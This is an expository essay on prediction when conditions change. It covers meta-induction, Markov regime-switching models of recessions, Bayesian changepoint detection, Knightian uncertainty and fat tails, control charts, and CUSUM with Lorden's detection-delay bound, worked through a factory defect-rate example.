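A method can have low regret and still be inaccurate, because regret only compares it with its rivals. Suppose the engineer's pool contains one forecaster who always says 2% and another who always says 10%, and the machine begins to produce 30% defects. Any good algorithm will move to the second forecaster and have almost no regret, but its forecasts will be wrong by 20 percentage points. Schurz accepts this. He claims that meta-induction is optimal, not that it is reliable, and says that even the best method may be only "the best of a bad lot". He recommends using meta-induction on top of whatever methods a person has, while always looking for better ones.

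He sensibly advises someone who thinks conditions are stable to add the method that is best in stable conditions to the pool, not rely on it alone. The engineer who could not choose between the whole record and the last 100 parts can add both methods to the pool. He then loses little if he is right about the conditions, and still has the other methods if he is wrong. But somebody has to think of the method that will suit the next conditions before they arrive, and that requires the sort of knowledge about tools and coolant that Norton recommends.

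Sterkenburg argued in a 2019 article that Schurz needs a notion of optimality that can handle an expanding pool, because people keep inventing methods. Schurz answers that a version of the theorem covers pools that grow without limit, provided they grow more slowly than exponentially. Some such restriction is unavoidable. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to predict 1,000 yes-or-no events, and one of them gets every event right. If the pool contained them all, the bound would be 1.47, which is more than the largest possible loss and so guarantees nothing.

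Tomoji Shogenji raised Goodman's problem for meta-induction. A method that has agreed with ordinary induction so far but predicts the opposite from the next round on has the same record as induction, so a meta-inductivist with only these two methods in her pool would weight them equally and predict 50%. Schurz replies that nobody uses such methods. His better answer is that the meta-inductivist need not include them in her pool. She can track a few basic methods and still do nearly as well as any method that switches among them, as long as the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

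This is a good reply to the charge that the guarantee ignores such methods, but it doesn't give her evidence that the switch won't happen next. Under fixed share, an immediate switch from a well-established method has a weight of roughly α, which she chose or tuned. Neither the tally nor the theorem can settle whether the machine will change at part 1,001.

David Wolpert raises a different objection, based on the "no free lunch" theorem. If we give every possible sequence of events equal weight, all prediction methods do equally well on average, so he sees no ground for preferring one to another. Schurz replies that equal weighting is itself a strong assumption, under which nobody could learn anything from experience. His own theorem doesn't need it because it holds for each sequence separately, whether i.i.d. or adversarial. This reply defends the theorem but leaves open whether the best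 method in the pool will predict well in the actual world.

### Justified for now

Sterkenburg thinks Schurz's argument achieves a lot, but finds two limits in its second step, from the success of meta-induction to ordinary induction. He treats ordinary induction as scientific method in general, competing with methods such as horoscopes. A meta-inductivist may give science more weight than any one rival and still not predict what science predicts, if many rivals agree with one another. Following science is justified only if its record is so much better than its rivals' that it receives nearly all the weight. Sterkenburg says this may be true but calls it a strong claim, perhaps too strong.

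His other criticism matters more when circumstances change. The argument justifies following science's *current* prediction because science leads at the moment, and perhaps its predictions for a few more rounds if the lead is large. But a rival might later overtake science, so the argument does not justify a policy of following it from now on.

In *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, Schurz tries to extend his meta-inductive defence of induction from single predictions to general claims, but concedes that claims meant to hold for all eternity need further principles. Other critics think Sterkenburg grants too much. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, denies that Schurz's argument justifies ordinary induction even for the next prediction. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, also attacks the second step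 of the argument and questions whether meta-induction selects ordinary induction in our world.

"For now" might be enough for the engineer, since he can ask again after every part. But how long "for now" lasts depends on which algorithm he uses. Four rounds after the break in the example with A and B, the Bayesian without sharing still puts practically all her weight on A, while fixed share puts 80% on B. Both have guarantees that hold in every possible world. Sterkenburg avoids choosing between optimal strategies by considering cases so clear that the strategies all make nearly the same prediction. The example was such a case while A was winning, but just after the break the two algorithms disagree. To prefer fixed share, the engineer has to care about sequences that switch, which he will do only if he thinks the machine might change.

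## Treating change as something that can be modelled, and the case against

An engineer who suspects that his machine might change can account for that possibility in his predictions. He assigns a probability to the defect rate changing at each step, rather than assuming it is fixed, and revises that probability as he inspects more parts. He can then infer from his observations whether circumstances have changed. Economists and statisticians have worked this way for decades, with some success. Their critics reply that nobody has any basis for assigning probabilities to the most damaging changes.

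### Recessions as a hidden state

The American economy usually grows, but every few years output shrinks for several quarters. Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, treated these episodes as switches between two regimes that economists cannot observe directly and have to infer from the growth figures.

Hamilton (2016) gives a simplified version in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*. In each quarter the economy is in a hidden state, either expansion (state 1) or recession (state 2). Growth equals the average for that state, *m*₁ or *m*₂, plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The states follow a *Markov chain*, so the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. The two free *transition probabilities* are *p*₁₁, the probability that an expansion continues into the next quarter, and *p*₂₂, the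 probability that a recession does.

Nobody has to tell the model when the recessions were. A computer searches for the five numbers that make the observed growth figures most probable. Hamilton compares the results with numbers based on the official dates, which a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) chooses (growth is in per cent a year, 1947–2004):

| | From the NBER's dates | From output figures alone |
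|---|---|---|
| Average growth in expansion, *m*₁ | 4.5 | 4.62 |
| Average growth in recession, *m*₂ | −1.2 | −0.48 |
| Standard deviation, σ | 3.5 | 3.34 |
| Probability that an expansion continues, *p*₁₁ | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Probability that a recession continues, *p*₂₂ | 0.78 | 0.74 |

Each new growth figure changes the probability of recession in two steps. Suppose an economist is 95% sure that the economy was expanding last quarter.

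1. She first allows for a switch. The probability of recession this quarter is 0.08 × 0.95 + 0.74 × 0.05, or about 11%.
2. Output then falls at an annual rate of 3%. On the estimates from output alone, such a figure is about ten times as probable in a recession as in an expansion. By Bayes's rule, the probability of recession rises to 56%.

One bad quarter leaves her undecided, as it should, because expansions contain bad quarters too. A second quarter at −3% raises her probability of a recession to 89%. By then, her growth forecast for the following quarter has fallen from 4.0% to 1.2%.

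In the 1989 paper, Hamilton concluded that shifts from positive to negative growth were a recurrent feature of the American business cycle, and that economists could use them to define recessions objectively. Boldin's *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model Approach* (1996) reports Hamilton's estimates that output fell by about 0.4% a quarter in recessions and rose by about 1.2% a quarter in expansions. The transition probabilities imply that recessions lasted about four quarters on average, and expansions about ten and a half. Hamilton also found that a typical recession went with a permanent 3% drop in the level of output, so output doesn't return to its old path even after growth goes back to normal.

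The regimes proved less solid than this suggests. Boldin refitted the model to revised data for the same years, 1952–1984, and recovered Hamilton's estimates only when the computer's search began from particular starting values. Two other sets of estimates fitted better, and in both the "recession" state was a collapse of more than 1.5% in a quarter that rarely or never lasted into the next one. Adding data up to 1986 made Hamilton's solution disappear. A model with three regimes (recession, normal expansion and rapid growth) held up better. The table's close match with the NBER's dates comes from a simpler model and a longer record, so it answers part of this criticism, but Boldin's results are still a reason not to treat a fitted regime as a fact about the economy.

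The method's record in use is better evidence. Since 2005 a website has published the model's probability of recession every quarter, one quarter late and without later revision. Hamilton, assessing his own method, describes this record and a reconstruction for earlier years as excellent at tracking the NBER's dates, but he committed himself publicly before the committee's dates were available.

He also advises keeping such models simple. When he wrote, the United States had had only 11 recessions since the war, which gave about 50 quarters of data from which to estimate everything about the recession state. *A Markov Switching Model of GNP Growth With Duration Dependence* (1997) dropped the assumption that a regime's age makes no difference, and found that expansions became less likely to end as they aged, while contractions became more likely to. That may well be true, but the finding rests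 on very few cases.

In every version, the economy moves among states whose properties are estimated from past data. The engineer could use such a model for a machine that alternates between 2% and 10% defects. If the rate rose to 30%, the model would assign the machine to the 10% state, just as meta-induction favours the best available method even when all of them are poor.

### The time since the last break

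In *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, Adams and MacKay (2007) draw each new regime's properties from a broad prior distribution instead of a fixed list of states. Their method tracks the *run length*, the number of observations since the last break. Paul Fearnhead and Zhen Liu independently worked out the same calculation in 2007, as *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) notes.

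The user supplies a *hazard rate* *H*, the probability that a break occurs at the next step, given that none has occurred yet in the current regime. It can depend on the regime's age, but a constant is simplest. For each possible run length *r*, let π(*r*) be the probability of the new observation, given only the data from the last *r* steps. Two equations then update the probabilities. If the run continues, it grows by one:

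P(*r*ₜ = *r* + 1, data to *t*) = P(*r*ₜ₋₁ = *r*, data to *t* − 1) × π(*r*) × (1 − *H*).

If a break occurs, the run length drops to zero, whatever it was before:

P(*r*ₜ = 0, data to *t*) = Σᵣ P(*r*ₜ₋₁ = *r*, data to *t* − 1) × π(*r*) × *H*.

Dividing each result by the sum of all the results gives the probability of each run length. A run length of zero means the break came just *after* observation *t*, so the second equation still uses the old run to calculate that observation's probability.

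Suppose the engineer packs his parts in boxes of 50 and counts the bad ones in each box. Twenty boxes have contained 20 bad parts in total, and he is sure that they all came from one regime. He sets *H* at 1% per box. His prior for a new regime is worth 20 imaginary parts with one defect, so it has an average rate of 5% but gives way quickly to real data. The tool now wears out, and each of the next three boxes contains five bad parts. For box 21, the old run gives that count a probability of 0.4%, and a fresh run gives it 5.6%. The calculation continues as follows:

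| | Old run continues | Break just before box 21 | Later break | Forecast defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After box 20 | 99.0% | 1.0% | – | 2.1% |
| After box 21 | 86.5% | 12.5% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| After box 22 | 26.1% | 70.5% | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| After box 23 | 2.5% | 93.2% | 4.3% | 9.2% |

At that point the whole record shows 35 defects in 1,150 parts, or 3.0%. The engineer no longer has to choose between a long memory and a short one. He makes a forecast from every possible length of memory and weights each by the probability that the current regime is that old. While the machine is stable, nearly all the weight goes to the forecast from the full record, and after a break the weight moves to forecasts from the recent boxes.

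However, he must supply *H*, the hazard rate. If it were one in 10,000 per box, the old run would still have a probability of about 73% after the same three boxes. A high *H* speeds up the response but, like a short memory, brings more false alarms. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) treats the hazard rate as a setting for the detector's sensitivity, and *Predictive change point detection for heterogeneous data* (2023) warns that accurate predictions become hard to obtain when the rate is very small. No choice of *H* removes the delay entirely, because the evidence of a break consists of observations made after it.

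Adams and MacKay tried the method on measurements from a well drilled through layers of rock, on British coal-mining disasters from 1851 to 1962, and on daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975. In the well data, drops in the run length match visible jumps between layers. For the shares, they modelled breaks in volatility and marked the oil embargo of October 1973 and President Nixon's resignation on the plot. But they don't count false alarms or missed breaks, and three years of financial news usually include some event close to a change in volatility. Later researchers have extended the method to other kinds of data, including sequences of images (*BLAST*, 2025).

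The method still assumes stability in how regimes are generated. It treats observations within a regime as i.i.d., and the properties of successive regimes as i.i.d. too. The engineer doesn't know when the next break will come or what the new defect rate will be, but he assumes that breaks come at a rate he can state and that new defect rates come from a distribution he can write down. If one bad steel bar spoils forty parts made by an otherwise sound machine, he will probably infer a break where there was none.

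### Arguing about events without a precedent

Some predictions are about events that have never happened, so there are no earlier breaks from which to estimate a hazard rate. People then argue about the *reference class*, the group of past cases from which to project. Christiano (2013), in *Induction*, asks how to judge the chance that a future war will wipe out humanity. If we class it with all wars, the chance looks tiny. If we class it with wars between nuclear powers, we have almost no past cases to use. He finds both choices unsatisfactory, since a war today is plainly more dangerous than one in 1500, but old wars are still some evidence about new ones.

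He proposes comparing hypotheses instead of arguing about classes. Each side states a generalisation that fits the record, and simpler generalisations get a higher prior probability. One natural choice is e⁻ᴷ for a hypothesis of complexity *K*, so that each extra unit of complexity divides the prior by about 2.7. We then multiply this prior by the probability of what actually happened, given the hypothesis.

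Suppose a sceptic argues that because society has survived for centuries without some catastrophe, a new technology is unlikely to cause it. The hypothesis that the catastrophe is improbable in any given year is simple, and it explains a record that would otherwise be surprising. Someone who fears the technology can reply that the catastrophe was impossible before the technology existed. In that case the record is unsurprising and doesn't support the sceptic's hypothesis. Christiano allows the same argument and reply about whether an ambitious project, such as building human-level machine intelligence, will succeed where nobody has before.

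When both hypotheses fit the record equally well, the choice between them depends on which is simpler, and that depends on the language in which people state them, as in Goodman's "grue" puzzle. Christiano suggests that the two sides find the concept that only one of them considers simple and ask whether it helps predict other things. "Nuclear weapon" does, because we need the concept to explain a great deal besides extinction. For the engineer, "steel from the new supplier" passes this test if the new steel also differs in hardness, but not if the phrase only marks the date after which he expects trouble.

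Christiano's scheme seems better than arguing over reference classes, because it gives people something definite to investigate. It doesn't produce a probability that anyone could check, because nobody can measure the complexity of a hypothesis about war stated in ordinary English. Christiano offers it as a way to conduct arguments, not as a mechanical method of prediction. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, reach a compatible result from statistics: statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem when someone makes predictions about many individuals at once, but they can't solve it for a single case, such as an unprecedented event.

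### Risks that nobody can measure

The American economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk* from *uncertainty* in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst, but he knows roughly what proportion will, so he can treat the breakages as a fixed cost. Knight called this risk. A manufacturer deciding whether to build a bigger factory faces what Knight called uncertainty, because his situation is so nearly unique that he has no group of similar cases in which to count successes and failures. He can form an estimate, and even judge how good it is, but he has no valid basis for a probability.

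If the factory has worn out several hundred cutting tools, the hazard rate for tool wear is a risk in Knight's sense, because the engineer can estimate it from the record. The chance that a new coolant will react with a new steel is not a risk in this sense, because he has no such record. He can still put the chance at 1%, and a Bayesian will tell him that any number he would bet on is a legitimate degree of belief. But Knight's distinction still holds, because the factory's record could have shown a 1% rate for tool wear to be wrong, while the engineer chose 1% for the coolant because he needed a number for the equation.

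The essayist and former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb adds that the missing cases are the ones that matter. Suppose a disaster has a one-in-1,000 chance of occurring in any year and would cost 10,000 units, so that the average cost is 10 units a year. A 50-year record has a 95% chance of containing no disaster, which gives an estimated cost of zero. If it contains one, the estimate is 200 units a year. No record of this length gives an estimate near 10, and most make the risk look smaller than it is. The records people consult also come from survivors, because firms destroyed by a disaster have stopped reporting.

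A model can pass tests on common losses and still underestimate the risk of rare ones. RiskMetrics, once perhaps the most widely used method for measuring market risk, assumed normally distributed returns, although large moves are far more common in real markets than that assumption implies. *Evaluating the RiskMetrics Methodology in Measuring Volatility and Value-at-Risk in Financial Markets* tested it on about 1,000 daily prices for each of 30 large American companies. The method worked well for the loss that a portfolio should exceed on one day in twenty, which helps to explain its popularity, but it put the risk of rarer and larger losses too low. In 1,000 days, a one-in-twenty loss should occur about 50 times, enough for a decent check, while a one-in-a-thousand loss should occur about once, if at all.

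In *The Fourth Quadrant* (2008) and his books, Taleb concludes that where rare events account for most of the total losses, people should change what they stand to lose instead of trying to improve their forecasts. They can hold reserves, borrow less, avoid depending on one supplier, and refuse any contract under which a single bad outcome would ruin them. A factory that can survive a disastrous month doesn't need to know which month it will be. The proposal's main strength is that it works even for breaks that nobody has imagined.

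### What a clean record can rule out

If *n* trials produce no failures, statisticians can put a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the probability of failure per trial. This assumes that each trial has the same probability *p* of failure, independently of the others. The probability of 1,000 trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, and less when *p* is higher. The upper bound after 1,000 such trials is therefore about 0.3%. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

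The calculation requires *p* to stay fixed, so we cannot use a thousand safe runs with a sharp tool to limit the failure rate of a blunt one. In *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, Eliezer Yudkowsky invents a spokesman for a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with the money of later ones. Everyone who has invested so far has got back 144% within two years, and the spokesman dismisses doubts about the scheme's hidden finances as mere theory. The record is accurate, but each payout uses up money that the scheme needs for the next one, so conditions change between the first payout and the thousandth.

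Even with *p* fixed, a record without failures doesn't show how large a failure would be. Suppose a trader has made $1,000 on each of 1,000 trades. At a failure rate of 0.3%, which is barely consistent with the record, and with a loss of $100,000 per failure, the trades would still earn about $700 each on average. With a loss of $1 million per failure, they would lose about $2,000 each. The record is the same in both cases, so someone has to read the contracts to find out whether the business makes or loses money.

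### Twenty-five standard deviations

By August 2007, a large fund run by Goldman Sachs had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. David Viniar, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, said the bank had been seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Commentators took this to mean events expected once in 100,000 years.

Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, worked out how improbable such a move would be if losses followed the normal curve:

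| Loss, in standard deviations | Expected once in |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3 years |
| 5 | about 14,000 years |
| 7 | about 3 billion years |
| 25 | about 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years |

An 8-standard-deviation loss should not have happened even once in the history of the universe, yet the bank claimed to have had several 25-standard-deviation losses. The paper concludes that investors must believe their managers were either incredibly unlucky or incompetent.

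Taleb had made the underlying argument about an earlier case, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which collapsed in 1998. Partners of the fund spoke of a "10 sigma" event, meaning ten standard deviations. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) he asks whether they were using the ruler to measure the table or the table to measure the ruler. His point is that so extreme a loss is a reason to doubt the model before blaming bad luck. On the normal curve, the probability of a loss that large is about one in 10²³. Under a *fat-tailed* distribution, large deviations are much more common. One convenient example (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation) produces a 10-sigma loss about once in 19 years of daily trading. If this were the only alternative, even someone who had been 99.9999% sure of the normal curve would, after one such loss,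 have to give it less than one chance in ten trillion.

Dowd and colleagues dismiss fat tails too quickly in a footnote. They argue that a 25-sigma loss would still be practically impossible if the decimal point in its probability moved a hundred places. But under the fat-tailed distribution just described, a loss that large occurs about once every 300 years.

But if the days were independent, two consecutive losses of that size would come about once in 22 million years, even on the fat-tailed curve. A simpler explanation for the run of losses is that the standard deviation had risen, and the bank was still using one from a calmer period. If volatility had gone up tenfold, each "25-sigma" loss would have been an ordinary 2.5-sigma loss, which happens on about one day in 160. A method like Adams and MacKay's, which allows for breaks in volatility, would probably have adjusted within days.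 So this famous example used against models is partly an argument for better models. But a fund that had borrowed heavily might not have survived that long, and recognising the new regime wouldn't have reversed the 27% loss.

### Shifts in the average

The econometricians David Hendry and Grayham Mizon have explained why forecasts fail badly after some breaks and hardly at all after others. In *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting* (2014), they separate three sources of surprise: ordinary chance variation, rare extreme draws from an unchanged distribution, and unanticipated shifts in the distribution itself. They hold that these shifts are a main cause of forecast failure in economics, above all *location shifts*, which are sudden changes in the average around which a series varies.

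Many economic models assume that a series returns to a long-run average after a disturbance. Suppose inflation has averaged 2%, and each quarter it closes half of any gap from that average. Then the average moves to 6%, and nobody notices. Inflation rises from 2% to 4%, 5% and 5.5% over the next three quarters. The old model still pulls every forecast back towards 2%, so it predicts 2%, 3% and 3.5% for those quarters. Each forecast is two points too low, and the error never shrinks. A forecaster who repeated last quarter's figure would be wrong by two points, then one, then a half.

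Other breaks do much less damage. If inflation were at 2% and began to close nine tenths of each gap from its average instead of half, with the average unchanged, the old model's forecast would still be right on average. Knowing this helps forecasters decide which kind of change to watch for. The difference between breaks also explains how a crude rule can beat a sophisticated model just after a break, even if the model had been much better before.

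Economists often assume that people form the best possible expectations from what they know today. Such expectations are unbiased if tomorrow's events come from the same distribution that people averaged over today. Hendry and Mizon also point out that this condition fails after an unanticipated location shift, so even intelligent people who use all their information will be systematically wrong. Unlike the Lucas critique, which concerned policy changes that people respond to, this argument applies even when nobody has responded to anything yet.

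This criticism still partly applies to regime-switching models. In Hamilton's model, the average growth rate shifts when the economy enters a recession, but the model already assigns that shift a probability. A shift is unanticipated if it leads to a state the model doesn't include, or if shifts happen more or less often than past data suggested. Forecasters can still adapt after such a shift by using last quarter's figure as their forecast, though in calm periods this is usually less accurate than drawing on a longer record.

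### What precaution costs

Limiting exposure also costs money. Reserves earn less than investments, a second supplier charges more for smaller orders, and a firm that insures itself against everything may lose its customers to a competitor that doesn't. If inspecting a part costs 10 cents and a bad part that reaches a customer costs $2, inspecting every part saves money only when the defect rate is above 5%. To decide whether to inspect, the engineer therefore has to estimate the defect rate, which precaution was supposed to make unnecessary.

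This reply is weaker for ruinous losses. A firm can reasonably pay a good deal to avoid bankruptcy without knowing its exact probability, since a bankrupt firm has no later profits to make up the loss. But the number of conceivable ruinous events is unlimited, and precautions compete for money and sometimes conflict. Holding cash, for example, protects a firm from a fall in share prices but exposes it to inflation. The firm has to decide which dangers to guard against, and it has little besides past experience to go on.

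Taleb answers that it is much easier to see that something is fragile than to predict the event that will break it. We can tell that a glass will break if someone drops it without forecasting when anyone will. This seems right, and it is a good reason to examine debts, contracts and single points of failure before working on hazard rates. But knowledge of fragility is still inductive. We know that glass is fragile because other glass has broken, and we trust this across many circumstances because the fragility depends on the material, not on who drops it. In Norton's terms, the judgement rests on a licensing fact that most changes in circumstances do not affect.

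Where people lack that kind of knowledge, they can misjudge exposure as badly as they misjudge probabilities. Before the crisis, banks held mortgage securities with high credit ratings as safe assets, so a banker who had decided to limit his exposure to risky assets might have bought more of these securities. A commentator quoted by Dowd and colleagues mocked Citigroup for a portfolio of subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) that its models valued at $55 billion until the downgrades.

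In *Learning What is Similar*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) model how people might estimate probabilities by giving more weight to similar past cases, while also learning from experience which cases count as similar. The paper calls this learning "second-order induction". It means that a single precedent can change people's expectations by more than it changes the frequencies. After one collapse of highly rated mortgage securities, for example, investors have another failure to count, and they also learn that a high rating is a poor guide to which securities resemble one another. But they learn this too late to anticipate that collapse. In *Induction Ain't What It Used to Be*, Ćirković and Walker (2021) argue that studying the past will become a less effective way to predict the future as time goes on. If they are right, limits on exposure will become more valuable, but it will be harder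 to know where to set them.

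## How soon a break can be detected

An engineer who trusts a changepoint model relies on past frequencies until the evidence points to a break, while one who follows Taleb prepares for the break without waiting for evidence. The first policy is fine if the evidence comes quickly and little damage occurs in the meantime. Since the 1920s, statisticians have studied how quickly a break can be detected, and for simple cases they have proved a limit on speed that no method can beat.

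### Chance causes and assignable causes

No one can write the letter *a* over and over and make every copy the same, because the paper is uneven, the pencil lead varies, and many influences we can't name also affect the result. But one person's letters vary only within a certain range, and a reader can still tell them from another person's. Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, used this example to explain what a manufacturer can expect of a production line. He worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, which was trying to make millions of telephone parts alike. He called a process *controlled* if past experience lets us predict, at least within limits, how it will vary.

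Shewhart used *chance cause* to mean any unknown cause of variation. Some systems of chance causes are constant, meaning that the probability of each result stays the same over time. For example, a particle suspended in a liquid moves irregularly as molecules hit it, but at a fixed temperature the probability of each movement stays the same. Shewhart found that most production processes also had causes of variation that did not belong to a constant system. He called these *assignable causes*, and experience had convinced him that engineers could find and remove them.

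This makes "normal" a state that an engineer can test for. That state doesn't depend on quality, since a machine that steadily makes 10% bad parts is as controlled as one that steadily makes 2%. If the worn machine runs at 10% for years, 10% becomes its normal rate, as it could for Norton but need not for Smith. Shewhart agrees with Smith that abnormal results are the ones that call for a special explanation, but he used probability to decide which results those are.

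His rule was to look for an assignable cause whenever a result falls more than three standard deviations from its expected value. He illustrated it with a year's figures for two kinds of telephone apparatus. Both averaged about 1% defective and had a worst month of about 3%, but the 3% was a reason to look for trouble only with type A, because inspectors checked more pieces of that type. They checked about 480 pieces of type A a month, so the monthly rate has a standard deviation of √(0.0109 × 0.9891/483), or 0.47 percentage points, and the upper limit is about 2.5%. Two months were above it. They checked only about 150 pieces of type B a month, which puts the limit at about 3.3%, and no month was above it.

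No theorem justifies setting the limits at three standard deviations, and Shewhart thought that only experience could. With narrower limits, engineers would more often look for trouble that isn't there, and with wider ones they would miss more real trouble. Shewhart reported that for about thirty telephone items, the share under control rose from 68% in 1923–24 to 84% by late 1926 as engineers removed causes they had found using the limits, and the average defect rate fell from 1.4% to 0.8%. In another case, some measurements of a new insulating material fell outside the limits. After researchers found and removed several causes, every result fell inside. They kept looking because the material was important, but found nothing more. These cases are useful evidence about both when to search and when to stop. However, the figures come from one company, over a few years in which other things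 may have improved too.

The limits also depend on data that may themselves contain a break. If the process changed while the engineer was collecting the data, the change inflates the overall standard deviation and makes the limits too wide to reveal it. Shewhart therefore kept the measurements in order, divided them into groups of four, and estimated the spread from the variation within groups. For the insulation data, this gave an estimate of 328 megohms instead of 465.

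### Adding up weak evidence

Shewhart's chart detects large changes quickly but small ones slowly. Suppose an engineer packs parts in boxes of 50 and investigates whenever a box contains five or more defective ones. At a steady 2% defect rate, a false alarm occurs on average about once every 312 boxes, or 15,600 parts. If the rate jumps to 10%, the chart takes fewer than two boxes on average to signal the change. If it rises only to 3%, the chart takes nearly 60 boxes, or about 3,000 parts.

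The reason, as Bourazas explains in *SPC slides 7*, is that the chart uses only the current observation and throws away recent history. Two bad parts in a box mean very little, but two in almost every box for a month mean a lot. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a procedure that keeps this evidence, the *cumulative sum* or CUSUM. For an engineer watching for a jump from 2% to 10%, it works as follows:

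1. He gives each part a score, the logarithm of its probability at the new rate divided by its probability at the old one. A bad part scores ln(0.10/0.02), or +1.61. A good part scores ln(0.90/0.98), or −0.085.
2. He adds the score to a running total.
3. If the total falls below zero, he sets it back to zero.
4. He raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold *h*.

In symbols, the total after part *n* is

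*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + ln(new(*x*ₙ)/old(*x*ₙ))),

where new(*x*) and old(*x*) are the probabilities of result *x* after and before the break. At 2% the average score is −0.051, so the total keeps drifting back to zero. At 10% it is +0.084, so the total climbs.

The third step prevents the delay that affected the straight rule, so a long good record delays an alarm no more than a short one. Without this step, a thousand good days would build up a large negative total, which the bad parts would have to cancel before they could trigger an alarm.

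With a threshold of about 5.7, the alarm goes off when any run of 12 parts contains four bad ones, or any run of 32 contains five. A bad steel bar that spoils forty parts will therefore set it off almost at once, and would also mislead a changepoint model. Shewhart would have accepted this alarm, because a bad bar is also an assignable cause.

### The shortest possible delay

Two numbers describe a detector's performance. The *detection delay* is the number of observations between a break and the alarm. The *average run length* is the average number of observations before a false alarm if no break occurs. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delay, so the problem is to find the shortest delay possible for a given average run length.

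Gary Lorden, a mathematician at the California Institute of Technology, answered this question in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971). Much of his early work on the problem came from collaborations with researchers at the nearby Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky's *Beyond boundaries* (2024). He judged each detector by its average delay when the break comes at the worst moment for detection, which for CUSUM is when the total is zero.

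His answer uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the new distribution and the old one:

*D* = Σ new(*x*) × ln(new(*x*)/old(*x*)),

where the sum runs over all possible results. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is also the average CUSUM score of an observation after the break, so it measures how much evidence of the break each observation provides. For the jump from 2% to 10%,

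*D* = 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.02) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.98) = 0.084.

Lorden showed that when false alarms are very rare, the best possible worst-case delay is approximately

ln(average run length)/*D*.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to text from language models, explains why the wait is about ln(γ)/*D*. To keep false alarms down to one in γ observations, a detector has to collect about ln(γ) units of evidence before raising an alarm, and each observation after the break adds *D* units on average.

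If the engineer accepts one false alarm per 10,000 parts on average, ln(γ) is 9.21. The formula then gives a delay of about 109 parts for a jump from 2% to 10%, and about 4,160 parts for a rise from 2% to 3%.

These figures are too pessimistic, because the formula is accurate only when false alarms are much rarer than this. It treats every part as a fresh chance of a false alarm, whereas the CUSUM total changes little from one part to the next. A threshold of 9.21 would in fact produce far fewer false alarms than one per 10,000 parts, and 5.7 is enough. The table compares the formula with a closer approximation for a CUSUM tuned to each change, with the same rate of false alarms:

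| Defect rate rises from 2% to | Evidence per part, *D* | Delay by Lorden's formula | Delay with CUSUM | Extra bad parts before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.084 | 109 | about 60 | 5 |
| 5% | 0.016 | 566 | about 240 | 7 |
| 3% | 0.0022 | 4,160 | about 1,000 | 10 |

No method is quicker than CUSUM by this standard. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) reports that George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal for Lorden's problem, not just when false alarms are very rare. An engineer who sees only whether each part is good or bad, and accepts one false alarm per 10,000 parts, has to expect a worst-case delay of about 60 parts after the large jump and about 1,000 after the small one.

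Because the formula contains a logarithm, making false alarms rarer adds little delay after a large break. Making them ten times rarer adds ln(10)/*D*, which is about 27 parts for the jump to 10% and about 1,000 for the rise to 3%.

The calculations assume that he knows the old rate and has guessed the new one correctly. A CUSUM tuned to 10% takes roughly 1,700 parts to detect a rise to 3%, because its average score is still negative at 3%. One tuned to 3% takes roughly 100 parts to detect a jump to 10%, instead of 60. So a wrong guess delays detection but doesn't prevent it, at least when the change is in the direction he expected. If he watches only for more defects, he will never notice a fall to 1%, which might mean that the inspection gauge has failed.

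### What "in time" means

An alarm comes in time if the loss during the delay is bearable. In the table, the large jump produces about five extra bad parts before the alarm, and the small one produces about ten because it goes unnoticed for much longer. At $2 for each bad part that reaches a customer, even the larger loss is only $20, so it isn't worth spending much to avoid. For changes like these, the engineer can rely on the tally until the alarm sounds.

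Whether an alarm comes soon enough also depends on when the loss becomes irreversible. A factory that keeps its last 200 parts in a warehouse can usually detect a jump in the defect rate to 10% before any of the affected parts leave the building. To do the same for a rise to 3%, it would have to keep several thousand. Similarly, a bank with large reserves can survive a run of bad days while its model adjusts. Some preparations for a break therefore work by allowing more time to detect it.

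Monitoring outcomes doesn't help when the first bad outcome is ruinous. If an event was impossible under the old distribution, *D* is infinite and a single observation is enough to detect the break. Detection can't be faster than that, but it was still too late for Russell's chicken, which got its strong evidence of a break on the morning it was killed. The trader from the earlier example is no safer if one loss can bankrupt him, even after 1,000 profitable trades. In such cases the engineer is right to prepare without waiting for an alarm, however good the detector is.

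An engineer can sometimes detect a break sooner by watching something other than the outcome. Suppose a part is bad when its diameter exceeds a limit, diameters are normally distributed, and wear raises their average without changing their spread. The jump from 2% to 10% bad parts then corresponds to a shift of 0.77 standard deviations. For a shift of δ standard deviations, *D* is δ²/2, or 0.30 here, which is about 3.5 times the evidence in a good-or-bad result. An engineer who measures diameters would notice the jump after about 24 parts instead of 60, and the rise to 3% after about 270 instead of 1,000, because the diameters of good parts shift too.

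This gives a numerical argument for Norton's advice to investigate the facts behind an induction, though it helps only an engineer who knows what to measure.
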